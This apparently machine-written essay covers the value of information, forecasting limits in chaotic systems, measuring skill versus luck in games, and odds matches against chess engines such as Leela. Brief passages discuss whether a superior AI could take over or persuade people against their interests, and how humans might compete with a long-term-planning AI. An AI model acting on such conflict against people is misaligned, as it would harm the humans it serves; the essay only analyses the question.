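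Being able to see the opponent's move can hurt a player in the same way. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) describes a game in which one player can pay for a chance to learn what the other has chosen. If the information is too cheap, the other player chooses a safe option more often to avoid being exploited, and both end up worse off. The first player would prefer to promise not to look, but cannot make the promise binding. In chicken, a driver who might otherwise have driven straight on has little choice but to swerve after seeing the other driver throw away the steering wheel.

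Information can also make both players worse off by removing a useful difference between them. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2021) describes a game, credited to Bassan and colleagues, in which two people guess the colour of a card. The second player hears the first player's guess before answering. If they give the same answer, each receives $2. If they differ, the one who is right receives $6 and the other nothing. When neither knows the colour, the second player does best to contradict the first, and each wins $3 on average. When both know it, both name the right colour and each receives only $2.

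A well-informed player can do worse than a badly informed one in the same game. In one version of an example from *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020), a project is worth 0.75 to each of two investors if both invest, while someone who invests alone loses 0.25. The first investor knows these payoffs exactly but can't tell what the second will do. The second has only a rough signal about the project, which is equally likely to be good or bad, and invests if it is good. The first still gains by investing, earning 0.25 on average. The second averages 0.375, because she shares the gains when she invests and loses nothing when she stays out.

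In these examples, the players' interests are not completely opposed. In a two-player zero-sum game, where they are, extra information can't lower a player's equilibrium payoff, as Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel prove for a broad class of such games. *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) points out that a player's ability to ignore the information doesn't prove this, since the opponent may still react to the player having it. The result holds because a player's equilibrium payoff in a zero-sum game is also the most the player can guarantee whatever the opponent does, and extra information can't reduce this guarantee.

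An outsider can sometimes profit from information that matters to the players. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, analysed such an outsider, whom they call a "maven". The maven can change the equilibrium of the game, and so manipulate the result, by choosing what to tell the players.

### The limits of foresight

So far the rules of the game have been simple enough to write down. In politics, war and business, a planner also has to predict how events will unfold, and in a chaotic system small errors in the starting information grow exponentially. If the error doubles at regular intervals, a forecast stays useful for

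useful horizon = doubling time × log₂(largest tolerable error / initial error)

Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless once the error is about 1,000 times its original size. The forecast is then good for ten days. Each additional day requires starting information twice as precise, so a rival whose information is 1,000 times as precise can see only ten days further, and one whose information is a million times as precise can see only twenty days further.

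The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made a similar argument about AI in a 2022 essay, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*. They argued that better information processing brings smaller gains as the time horizon gets longer. A sophisticated weather model predicts tomorrow's weather much better than a simple one, but far enough ahead both do little better than the seasonal average. They expected the same in economics and politics, so an AI system's advantage over people would be greatest in short-term tasks.

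In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argued that much of the error in such forecasts comes from real randomness and that people are already close to the limit of accuracy. Chaos is a good reason to think that a limit exists, but only a comparison of actual forecasts can show how close people are to it. Repetition favours the better forecaster, as it does the stronger side in any contest. Someone who wins 52 per cent of even bets will be ahead after 1,000 independent bets about 89 per cent of the time.

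Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. The argument from unpredictability is weaker there, because a persuader doesn't need to predict far ahead. A conversation may last only a few minutes, and the persuader can try something else after each reply.

The same point leads to a more general objection, that control can take the place of prediction. Suppose a ship is a kilometre off course and its error doubles every day. After ten days without correction, it will be about 1,000 kilometres off course. If the crew can find their position to within a kilometre and correct their course every day, they will never be more than about two kilometres off, however long the voyage. They don't need to know where the currents would have taken them. Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed in *Controlling Chaos* (1990) that small, well-timed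 adjustments can hold a chaotic system in a regular cycle, because the sensitivity that makes the system hard to predict also lets small changes have large effects.

Barak and Edelman could accept much of this, since making frequent corrections is a short-term skill. They argued that people could compete successfully against an AI system with long-term plans by using systems with short-term goals as tools. Whether that would work depends partly on who can observe and act faster.

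Control also requires the means to act. If the ship's engine can correct only half a kilometre a day, the ship will be 1.5 kilometres off course after one day, 2.5 after two and 4.5 after three, even if the crew always know exactly where they are. In a contest, the opponent also makes corrections, often in the opposite direction. A side that reacts quickly can do without long-range forecasts only if it has enough resources to keep up with both the errors and the opponent.

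## Skill and chance measured from match results

Nobody plays chess or poker perfectly, so theory alone can't show how much skill matters in such games, but match records can help. If last month's winners also tend to win this month, something more than chance is affecting the results. At roulette, past winners are no more likely to win than anyone else. Both sides in most of these games also start with equal resources, so a win can't be explained by a resource advantage at the start.

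### Chess with half the results decided by a coin

Duersch and colleagues built a scale of skill from such records. They collected 4.25 million games of chess, 222,000 games of Go, 192,000 two-player poker tournaments and the results of several other games. In each poker tournament, both players paid $3.50, started with equal chips and played until one had them all. Each tournament counted as one match.

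Every player began with an Elo rating of 0, and the researchers updated the ratings after each match. A large k, the constant in the Elo update, makes ratings adjust quickly to real differences in skill but also jump after a lucky win. For each game, the researchers chose the k that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. The best value was 57 for chess and 4.9 for two-player poker, so a single result is much weaker evidence of skill in poker than in chess.

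The researchers then calculated the standard deviation of the ratings, a measure of how widely they spread around their average, for players with at least 25 matches. When they replaced every poker result with a coin flip, the standard deviation fell below 0.02, close to the zero expected in a game of pure chance.

A standard deviation alone does not show whether a game is mostly skill, so Duersch and colleagues created a benchmark, an artificial game called 50%-chess. They replaced a random half of the chess results with coin flips, adjusted to produce draws as often as real chess does, and then recalculated the players' ratings from the altered results.

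| Game | Standard deviation of ratings | Win chance for a player one standard deviation better | Matches needed to be ahead with 75% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 278.9 | 83.3% | 1 |
| Chess | 171.7 | 72.9% | 3 |
| 50%-chess | 44.9 | 56.4% | 27 |
| Two-player poker | 22.9 | 53.3% | 105 |

The figures for chess and 50%-chess in the third column are really expected scores, since both include draws. The poker figure comes from putting a difference of 22.9 points into the Elo formula:

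win chance = 1 / (1 + 10^(−22.9/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.877) = 0.533

In 105 matches, the better poker player wins 56 on average and needs 53 to be ahead. Luck typically moves the total by about five wins in either direction, so the better player falls short about a quarter of the time. Heidelberg University's press release *Skat and Poker* (2020) describes the better player as "75 per cent more likely" to have won more games, but that wording implies a probability of only 64 per cent. With a probability of 75 per cent, the better player is three times as likely to be ahead as behind.

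Duersch and colleagues classify poker as predominantly a game of chance because its players' ratings spread less than those in 50%-chess, which is chess with half the results replaced by coin flips. They had to replace about three quarters of the chess results to get a spread as narrow as poker's. The spread was only slightly wider in backgammon than in poker, and it was wider in tennis than in chess. Players' past results still helped predict their later ones in all the two-player games, including poker.

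The percentages depend on what counts as pure skill. Duersch and colleagues also simulated a game in which the better player always wins, and had to replace about 85 per cent of its results to match poker. The results also depend on how many matches a player must have played to be included, because ratings start at 0 and move away from it slowly when k is small. With a minimum of 100 matches, the standard deviation for two-player poker rises to 30.8 and the better player needs 59 matches. With no minimum, it falls to 6.1 and the better player needs 1,471. Poker stayed below 50%-chess each time, so its position relative to the benchmark is more reliable than the exact figures.

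### Luck and depth

Ratings can be close together because chance decides many matches or because the players are about equally good. Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, tried to separate these causes with a formula that has a parameter for each:

p = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e^(−β(s₁ − s₂)))

Here p is the first player's probability of winning, and s₁ and s₂ are scores for the two players' strength. The luck parameter, α, is the probability that a coin toss decides the match. Otherwise the match is a contest of skill, and the stronger player's probability of winning follows the same kind of curve as the Elo formula. If α is 0.2, even an infinitely good player loses one match in ten on average.

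The other parameter, β, is the depth of competition. Jerdee and Newman scale the scores so that the typical gap between two randomly chosen players is 1. They define one level of skill as the gap, about 174 Elo points, at which the better player wins 73 per cent of the time when luck is zero. Depth is the number of levels between a typical pair of players.

They fitted the formula to sports, games and social hierarchies. In a school, for example, a pupil "won" against another pupil who named them as a friend but whom they did not name in return. A university department won when another department hired one of its doctoral graduates. The last column of the table comes from putting the estimated luck and depth into the formula with a gap of 1.

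| Competition | Depth (β) | Luck (α) | Chance that the better of a typical pair wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrabble | 0.68 | 0.09 | 65% |
| Chess | 1.17 | 0.07 | 74% |
| Soccer | 1.73 | 0.04 | 84% |
| School friendships | 3.54 | 0.05 | 95% |
| Hiring by computer science departments | 4.25 | 0.01 | 98% |
| Mice | 26.48 | 0.25 | 88% |
| Hyenas | 100.58 | 0.02 | 99% |

Depth depends on who competes as well as on the game, so soccer's greater depth doesn't mean that it requires more thought than chess. The soccer data came from men's international matches, in which some teams are far stronger than others. Jerdee and Newman also removed draws, which made up 10 to 30 per cent of the matches in chess and soccer, and this makes the stronger side's advantage look larger than it is. They suggest that sports are shallow because people prefer to play and watch matches between fairly equal opponents,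 whereas two very unequal hyenas can still compete for dominance.

This preference for equal opponents also makes luck hard to measure. Suppose one game has a depth of 0.5 and no luck, while another has a depth of 1.07 and a coin toss decides half its matches.

| Gap between the players | Stronger player wins: no luck, depth 0.5 | Stronger player wins: luck 0.5, depth 1.07 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56% | 57% |
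| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 73% | 70% |
| 4 | 88% | 74% |

The two games give almost the same results until the players are very unequal. If strength follows a normal distribution, as the model assumes, a gap of 4 or more occurs in only about one random pairing in 16,000. Organisers who match similar players make such gaps even rarer. Jerdee and Newman therefore could not rule out either zero luck or a moderate amount of it for the sports and games they studied.

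Luck is easier to detect in a deep hierarchy. The stronger mouse of a typical pair should almost never lose, so frequent upsets are a sign of luck. When Jerdee and Newman fitted the mouse data without a luck parameter, the estimated depth fell from 26.5 to 2.1, not far above the estimate for soccer. Leaving luck out of the model can make a deep hierarchy with many upsets look shallow.

Jerdee and Newman found little evidence of luck in sports and games, while Duersch and colleagues concluded that most of the games they studied depend mainly on chance. The findings differ largely because the two groups define luck differently. Jerdee and Newman count something as luck only if it would let a weak player beat an infinitely good one, and they attribute other upsets to shallow competition. In their model, 50%-chess would have a luck parameter of about one half and about the same depth as ordinary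 chess. In Duersch and colleagues' method, the added luck instead appears as a narrower spread of ratings.

The two studies also covered different sets of games, and Jerdee and Newman's did not include poker or backgammon. Their results for chess are fairly close. The other study's standard deviation of 171.7 points implies a typical gap of 243 points between two randomly chosen players, or 1.4 levels, compared with Jerdee and Newman's estimate of 1.17.

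### Direct evidence from poker

A more direct test of skill in poker is to identify good players in advance and see how they do. Levitt and Miles (2011), in *The Role of Skill Versus Luck in Poker*, did this for the 57 tournaments of the 2010 World Series of Poker. They picked out 720 skilled players from more than 32,000 entrants, using magazine and website rankings, points from a televised tour, earlier tournament wins and the previous year's prize money.

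The skilled players made an average return of 30.5 per cent on their entry fees, or more than $1,200 per tournament, while everyone else lost an average of 15.6 per cent, or over $400 per tournament. The organisers kept an average of 7.5 per cent of the fees, so a player of average ability would expect to lose money.

Much of the gap came from a single tournament, the Main Event, which took 36 per cent of all the money players paid in. Without it, the skilled players gained 9.8 per cent and the others lost 13.8 per cent, which roughly halves the gap. The prizes are also very unequal, and about nine entrants in ten win nothing. The skilled players were only 12 per cent more likely than average to win any prize money, so they too won nothing in nearly nine tournaments in ten. Skill had a large effect on average profits but was hard to see in the result of any one tournament.

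In *Beyond Chance?*, Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015) studied a year of play by more than 600,000 accounts in online poker games that players can join or leave between hands. They ranked players who had played at least 1,000 hands in the first six months by their winnings, adjusted for the number of hands played and how variable their results were. Of the players in the top tenth who kept playing, 21 per cent were in the top tenth again in the next six months, and 5 per cent fell to the bottom tenth. In a game of pure chance, both figures would be about 10 per cent.

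To find out how long skill takes to show, the researchers compared the best and worst 1 per cent of players from the first six months. They drew equal numbers of hands at random from each group's play in the second six months and checked which group had won more. They used later hands so that a player who ranked highly after a lucky period would not get credit for the same luck twice.

| Hands played | Chance that the better group is behind |
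|---|---|
| 10 | 47% |
| 100 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 4% |

The better group was ahead 75 per cent of the time after 1,471 hands. Potter van Loon and colleagues treat this as the point where skill and chance are equally important. Suppose skill decides who is ahead with probability π and a coin toss decides the rest of the time. The better player is then ahead with probability π + (1 − π)/2, which is 75 per cent when π is one half. Playing 1,500 hands at one table takes about 19 to 25 hours, but many experienced players play at several tables at once.

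The figure of about 1,500 hands comes from comparing two extreme groups. When the researchers compared the best and worst tenths, the better group needed 6,512 hands. The groups mostly played against people outside them, so the simulation compares how well they did against players in general, not how they would do against each other.

The choice of players also explains some of the difference between results for poker tournaments. *Measuring skill and chance in different versions of Poker* (Lambrecht, 2020) used the same two-player tournaments that gave the figure of 105 matches. When a player at the top 1 per cent mark meets one at the bottom 1 per cent mark, the better player wins 66.9 per cent of matches and needs only five matches to have a 75 per cent chance of being ahead.

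Whether chance predominates in poker depends on the players and the length of play, so a court that asks the question has to specify both. Chance nearly always predominates in a single hand, but skill predominates over a year of play between very unequal players. Professional players can accept a small advantage in each match because they play so many and look for weak opponents.

### Why equal opponents make chance more important

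Chance can account for much of the variance in results even in a game without cards or dice. *Ludometrics* (Gilbert and Wells, 2018) illustrates this with a game in which one player names a position in the decimal digits of pi, such as the 31,415,926th, and the other has ten seconds to name the digit. The answer is fixed, but a person can only guess it. Chess players face a milder version of this problem. They can't examine every continuation, and they sometimes notice a good move that they would miss on another day.

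Gilbert and Wells count such ups and downs in performance as luck. This is broader than chance in the strict sense, since overlooking a move is the player's own mistake. But match results alone don't show whether the favourite lost because of bad cards or because they played worse than usual.

In one of their models, a player's performance in a match is a fixed level of skill plus a random fluctuation, and the better performance wins. If the fluctuation has a variance of 1, then

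skill's share of the variance in performance = variance of skill / (variance of skill + 1)

Suppose skill in a chess club has a variance of 4, and chance adds a variance of 1 to performance. Skill then accounts for four fifths of the variance in performance. If a tournament admits only the club's best members, and their skill has a variance of 0.25, skill accounts for only one fifth. The game is the same and the average player is better, but chance has more influence on the results. The tournament players would still beat the rest of the club as often as before.

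Gilbert and Wells call this effect the "paradox of skill", a term from Michael Mauboussin's book *The Success Equation*. They estimated the share of variance that comes from fluctuation among elite competitors.

| Competition | Share from fluctuation in a single match |
|---|---|
| Professional Go | 59% |
| Top-level chess | 64% |
| National Basketball Association | 68–76% |
| National Hockey League | 86–88% |
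| Major League Baseball | about 90% |

We can infer little about amateurs from these shares. A professional baseball team would presumably beat a school team nearly every time, although its games against other professional teams are close to coin tosses. As an extreme case, Duersch and colleagues point out that their method would classify chess as a game of chance if all players were exactly equal in skill.

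Matching players of similar strength also makes skill appear to matter less. In the records that Duersch and colleagues used, a chess player's average past score accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variance in single results. The calculation ignored the strength of the opponents, so a player who improved and then faced stronger opposition could keep the same average. The low figure is therefore a poor guide to how much past scores would explain if players met at random.

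Lambrecht found a slight sign of the same effect in fast poker tournaments. The standard deviation of ratings was 5.4 in tournaments with a $3.50 entry fee and 4.8 in those with a $60 fee. He suggests that players at higher stakes may have more experience and so be closer in skill. The difference is small, though, and he had only 617 regular players at the higher stakes.

### One contest or many

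Repetition helps the better player because skill adds up faster than luck. If a player wins each match with probability p, the player's average lead after n matches, in wins minus losses, is n(2p − 1). Luck typically moves the lead by about the square root of n, since lucky and unlucky results partly cancel out. With a 53.3 per cent chance of winning each match, the average lead after 105 matches is about 7, and luck typically moves it by about 10. After 10,000 matches, the average lead is about 660, and luck typically moves it by about 100.

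When p is close to one half, the number of matches needed to be ahead with 75 per cent probability is roughly

n = 0.114 / (p − 0.5)²

Halving the better player's advantage therefore quadruples the number of matches needed, so a modest change in the players or the rules can raise that number from a few to dozens.

Skill also explains more of the variance in results when more games are played. In data from Potter van Loon and colleagues, individual players' results from the first six months explained about 5 per cent of the variance in their results from the next six. The researchers then sorted the players into 100 groups by their earlier results and pooled each group's hands. This raised the average number of hands in the first period from about 7,000 per player to 2.1 million per group. The earlier results then explained 80 per cent of the variance, because pooling had averaged out most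 of the luck.

The better poker player from the earlier example loses 47 per cent of single matches, so a victory in one decisive contest is weak evidence that the winner was better. The strength of that evidence depends on how many chances the contest gives the better player to gain an advantage. A long chess game gives dozens, so one lucky move may matter less there than one lucky card in a short poker match.

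In Lambrecht's data, skill has less effect on the result in "hyper turbo" poker tournaments. Players start with 500 chips instead of 1,500, and the forced bets begin at the same size, so fewer hands decide the winner. Players also have less time for each decision. A top player's chance of beating a bottom player, by the same 1 per cent marks, falls from 66.9 per cent to 54.4 per cent, and the number of matches needed rises from 5 to 59. Some of the change may come from the time pressure, which Lambrecht could not separate from the effect of having fewer chips.

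Repeated play also helps skill outweigh luck only if the player can afford to continue. Suppose a player wins 53.3 per cent of even-money bets, always stakes the same amount and stops only when the money runs out. A player who starts with enough money for B bets will eventually lose it all with probability (0.467/0.533)^B. This is 88 per cent for a player who starts with enough for one bet, 52 per cent for five bets and 7 per cent for twenty, although all three players are equally skilled.

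## Chess and Go games with unequal starting material

Games at odds, in which the stronger player starts with less material, measure how much extra material the weaker player needs to match the stronger one. Ordinary match records show only how often the better player wins. Removing one of the stronger player's pieces changes the resources without changing either player's skill. If the stronger player still wins, the organiser can remove more until the two score equally.

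The organiser can also keep the handicap fixed and look for the opponent who would score exactly half. If the player giving odds scores a fraction s against opponents with known ratings, turning the Elo formula round gives

break-even rating = opponents' average rating + 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

For example, a score of 75 per cent against opponents with an average rating of 2000 gives a break-even rating of about 2190. Chess engines are convenient for such tests because they are so much stronger than people that a game can be close even when the engine has a large handicap.

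### An amateur against Stockfish

The blogger titotal described a series of games against the engine Stockfish 14 in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*. Stockfish had an estimated rating of 3549, compared with 2853 for Magnus Carlsen and about 1100 for titotal. With equal material, the Elo formula gives an 1100-rated player an expected score of less than one in a million against Stockfish.

| Missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's results |
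|---|---|
| Queen | 9 wins in 10 games |
| Two bishops | 2 wins in 4 games |
| Rook | 1 win in about 50 games |
| Knight | Lost every game |

With an extra queen, titotal avoided leaving pieces undefended and exchanged pieces at every opportunity. Players usually count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, so these games began at 39 points to 30. Once both sides have exchanged all their knights and bishops, the count is 27 to 18, and the nine-point lead has grown from 30 per cent to 50 per cent of the opponent's material. Such exchanges help the side that is ahead in Hirshleifer's ratio form, as chess players also find in practice, but would change nothing in his difference form. Exchanges also leave the engine with fewer pieces for setting traps.

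An extra rook helped titotal much less than two extra bishops, although it counts for only one point less. A rook starts in the corner and usually does little until late in the game. Titotal therefore played the opening on nearly equal terms with Stockfish, and usually lost the advantage before the rook could take part.

### Engines trained to give odds

Ordinary engines were also poor at giving odds to strong players. In 2020, the grandmaster David Smerdon played six games against the engine Komodo, which started without one of its knights. He lost the first and won the other five. A later version, Komodo Dragon, won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 in three matches against grandmasters at the same odds, according to *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024).

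Volunteers then adapted Leela Chess Zero, a free chess engine, for games at odds. At first they only changed its settings. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* (2024) put the strength of the version that played without a queen at about 1800 on the rapid rating scale of Lichess, a chess website. Later the volunteers trained neural networks specially for odds games. In an unofficial match in 2024, one of these networks started each game without a knight against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. It won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2, with 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds per move.

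The next two years brought results against stronger players and with larger handicaps.

| Date | Opponent | Handicap | Time for the human | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 3.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 8.5–0.5 |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 14–2 |
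| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 9.5–4.5 |
| July 2025 | Jaan Ehlvest | Queen | 3 minutes | 3–1 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen for knight | 3 minutes + 1 second | 14–20 |

Nakamura was second in the world rankings when he lost 14–2, The Spectator reported. He won the first game and later lost ten in a row. In the online discussion *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025), Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds engines on his home computers, pointed out that Nakamura had still done better than others in the world's top 50, who had scored 4 per cent in 80 games against the same version without winning one. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), Kaufman added that Nakamura had expected an extra rook to make more of a difference than it did. Ehlvest, a former world number five, had an extra queen, but he was 63 by then and thought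 he had moved too fast, as Kaufman recounts in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*. Four games are also too few to conclude much from.

In the 2026 contest, Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. In the first 300 games against grandmasters and international masters (the title below grandmaster), the engine scored over 86 per cent, so Kaufman allowed the players more time. They then played more than 400 games at the slower speed, and only Xiong finished ahead. He had one of the highest blitz ratings in the world but lost more games than he won on his first day. A second challenge, in which Leela starts without either knight, opened on 21 March 2026.

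Most of these were blitz games, with only a few minutes per player, which favours a machine that needs about a second per move. At the Jerusalem chess club in November 2025, the human players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela still played at blitz speed, with up to 12 games at once on one home computer. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports 31 games in which Leela started without a rook. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of 2166, which gives a break-even rating of 2321. Against titled opponents, the break-even rating was 2417.

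The operators estimate that, at classical time limits, Leela without a rook is an even match for a player rated about 2400. Luck alone could easily move a break-even rating based on 31 games by 60 points in either direction. Many of the players were also young, and the rating of a fast-improving player tends to lag behind their strength, which would put the true figure higher. The operators' estimate for an extra knight, about 2600, rests on less evidence. Leela won both of its knight-odds games in Jerusalem, but one was against a player rated only 2081. Ten months earlier, an older version had narrowly lost its match with Benjamin.

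Every player who beat Leela at rook odds in Jerusalem had an accuracy score of at least 97 per cent. The score compares a player's moves with an engine's. Some players who scored 90 to 92 per cent lost. The operators conclude that winning with an extra rook takes nearly perfect play. But players who are far ahead also tend to score high, because many moves keep the win, so the winners' lead may explain some of their accuracy.

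### Playing for the opponent's mistakes

An ordinary engine chooses its moves as if the opponent will always find the best reply. This guarantees the best result a player can force in a zero-sum game, but an engine that starts without its queen is lost against correct play. It calculates that every move loses, so it has little basis for choosing a trap that most people would fall into over an exchange that loses slowly.

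Leela's developers dealt with this by building human mistakes into both the training and the search. They started from a strong existing network and generated 100,000 to 500,000 games for each new one, according to Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. In these games, a version of Leela with missing pieces played against a network that imitated human players. The two never swapped colours, so the new network learned how to play at a disadvantage on one side and how people respond on the other.

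Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, describes the change to the search. Leela looks ahead by building a tree of possible continuations. Each time it passes through a position in the tree, it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average result the move has given so far, and P is the probability the network gave the move before any search. N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to the move, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have worked well, and the second favours promising moves with few visits. As visits accumulate, the search concentrates on each side's best moves.

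Search contempt keeps this rule for the engine's own moves but applies it to the opponent's replies only up to a fixed number of visits. After that, it picks the opponent's replies at random, in proportion to how often the search had visited each one by then, even if further search shows that one of them is a blunder.

Suppose Leela can set a trap. Its expected score is 0.9 if the opponent makes the natural reply and 0.05 if the opponent finds a better reply that is hard to see. If 80 per cent of the visits have gone to the natural reply at the freeze, search contempt values the trap at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.73. An ordinary search would eventually find the better reply and value the trap at close to 0.05. If a quiet alternative is worth 0.10, Leela plays the quiet move with an ordinary search and sets the trap with search contempt.

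Joshi tested both methods without a queen against the same fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Games won, ordinary search | Games won, search contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, the engine eventually got worse at giving odds as it calculated further, because it also treated the opponent as able to see further. So before the change, the developers limited the search to about 800 positions per move when the engine played without a queen, 10,000 without a rook and 20,000 without a knight. Joshi reports that search contempt added about 150 Elo points in online games against people. But Kolby Mcgowan, one of the developers, wrote in the same discussion as Kaufman that even with this method, a long enough search finds the replies that defeat the engine's own tricks.

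The engine also keeps the game complicated by avoiding exchanges. Kaufman considered this right against any opponent, because being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4. He found the odds engines far better than ordinary ones at beating networks trained on human games, and thought their advantage against traditional engines was probably smaller but still clear.

### What the exchange rate depends on

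A knight is not worth a fixed number of Elo points. The table uses Kaufman's estimates, quoted by titotal, of the ratings at which two human players would be evenly matched if the stronger one started without a knight. The last column shows the score the Elo formula predicts for the stronger player when both start with equal material.

| Weaker player | Stronger player | Gap | Stronger player's expected score without the handicap |
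|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1100 | 200 | 76% |
| 1100 | 1400 | 300 | 85% |
| 1400 | 1800 | 400 | 91% |
| 1800 | 2400 | 600 | 97% |

Kaufman estimated that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is an international master, but might be worth only 50 for an average eight-year-old. Weak players lose pieces by accident so often that one extra piece hardly matters, while a master can usually keep it and turn it into a win. These figures are one grandmaster's impressions from years of teaching, though he had played many such games.

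They also conflict with the simplest use of the ratio form, in which a fixed ratio of resources multiplies a side's odds of winning by a fixed amount, or adds a fixed number of Elo points. A knight would then be worth the same number of Elo points to players of every strength. If Kaufman is right, the formula needs a higher decisiveness for strong players than for weak ones.

Thinking time also changes the rate. In blitz games without a rook against players in the world's top 50, Leela's break-even rating was 2909, compared with 2321 at classical speed in Jerusalem. The operators estimate from this that strong players who receive a rook are about 600 Elo points better at classical speed than at blitz. The usual estimate for ordinary chess is about 500. But the two sets of games had different opponents, and Leela tends to allow an early draw when the opening goes badly, which lowers its score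 against weaker players who accept. Counting only the titled players in Jerusalem, the gap is 492 points, so the evidence that odds increase the effect of time is weak.

Kaufman separately estimated that tripling Nakamura's thinking time would gain him about 200 points. Over a 60-move game, 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move gives 5 minutes, and the Jerusalem time limit gives 2 hours. A gain of 600 points over that range and a gain of 200 points for a tripling both equal roughly 130 points per doubling of the person's thinking time. Time is a resource like material, and these matches give almost all of the extra time to one side.

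The size of a handicap also depends on which piece is missing. The usual point counts for pieces are more accurate late in the game than at the start. The operators of Leela value each piece by how much its absence from the starting position hurts the player, using the pawn in front of the king's bishop as the unit.

| Missing piece | Usual count | Estimated value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 | 3 |
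| Bishop | 3 | 3.5 |
| Rook | 5 | 4 |
| Queen | 9 | 8 |

On this scale, two bishops are worth about 7 and a rook about 4, if the bishops' values simply add up. That fits titotal's results much better than the usual counts of 6 and 5. It also matters which knight is missing. In *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), Kaufman says that Leela scored evenly against Benjamin without its king's knight but struggled without its queen's knight.

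Practice with the handicap also matters. Xiong thought many fast games with an extra queen had prepared him for the 2026 challenge. The grandmaster David Paravyan played well over a hundred blitz games against Leela at knight odds before he won one, and later won a few more. Ordinary chess ratings don't measure this experience, so two players with the same rating may need different handicaps.

### What more search buys

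An engine can improve by searching more positions before each move. Programmers often estimate that doubling the search adds 50 to 70 Elo points in ordinary chess. The gain shrinks at high levels, where most games end in draws.

Joshi's results allow a similar estimate for games without a queen. If winning percentages are treated as expected scores, search contempt gained about 150 Elo points when the search grew from 100 to 800 positions, or 50 points per doubling. It gained another 205 points between 800 and 20,000 positions, or about 44 per doubling. Over the same ranges, ordinary search gained 100 points and then lost about 80.

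Each doubling of the engine's search helped a little less than the one before, but the total gain was large. Playing without a queen, the engine went from losing most of its games to winning most of them when it searched 200 times as much. With ordinary search, it won about a quarter of its games after the same increase.

A larger search does not always bring an immediate, visible improvement in results against people. After three games against Benjamin, who had won the first two, the operators raised Leela's limit from 20,000 to 30,000 positions. It then outscored him over the remaining five. Kaufman acknowledged that this could have been a coincidence. The formula for doublings supports this possibility, since a 50% larger search should add only about 30 points, too few to show up in five games.

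### Handicap stones in Go

Go has had a regular handicap system for centuries. Players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory, and the weaker player may start with several stones already in place. Among amateurs, a difference of one rank traditionally corresponds to one stone, so a gap in skill can be expressed as a number of stones.

In January 2018, Tencent's Go program Fine Art gave Ke Jie, one of the best players in the world, a two-stone handicap and won. Go players often guess that two or three stones would make an even game between a top professional and the strongest programs today. A professional might give an ordinary club player nine stones. On this scale, the best human players are much closer to the best programs than club players are to professionals.

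Handicaps between programs can be a poor guide to handicaps against people. In 2017 DeepMind said that a new version of its Go program AlphaGo could give three stones to the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. One of AlphaGo's developers warned that this did not mean the new version could give three stones to a person. A program may have weaknesses that only a similar program finds, just as people have weaknesses that an engine trained on human games can exploit.

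KataGo, a strong free program, has a setting for handicap games that resembles search contempt. With it on, the program plays as though it will search further than its opponent, so it takes more risks when behind.

### One grandmaster against thousands

Extra players are a different kind of resource. In 1999, the world champion Garry Kasparov played one game over the internet against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move. Both sides started with all their pieces and had a day for each move. Four young players advised the voters, and the team discussed its analysis on a public forum that Kasparov could also read.

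Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months of play, and said he had never put so much effort into a game. Most of the voters would have lost to him quickly on their own, but by working together they reached an endgame that was difficult for both sides.

But 50,000 players were not 50,000 times as strong as one, because the team could make only one move at a time. Each additional member helped only by finding a better move and persuading enough others to vote for it. Much of the credit belongs to the advisers, especially Irina Krush, whose analysis many voters followed. One game isn't enough to tell how much the team gained from its size and how much from having a few strong players and a way to identify their best ideas.

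### What the games suggest about larger conflicts

Some writers on AI use chess to argue about a conflict between people and a more intelligent machine. titotal recounts that Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared such a conflict to an amateur playing a grandmaster. Miles saw little point in working out the details of the fight, because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent".

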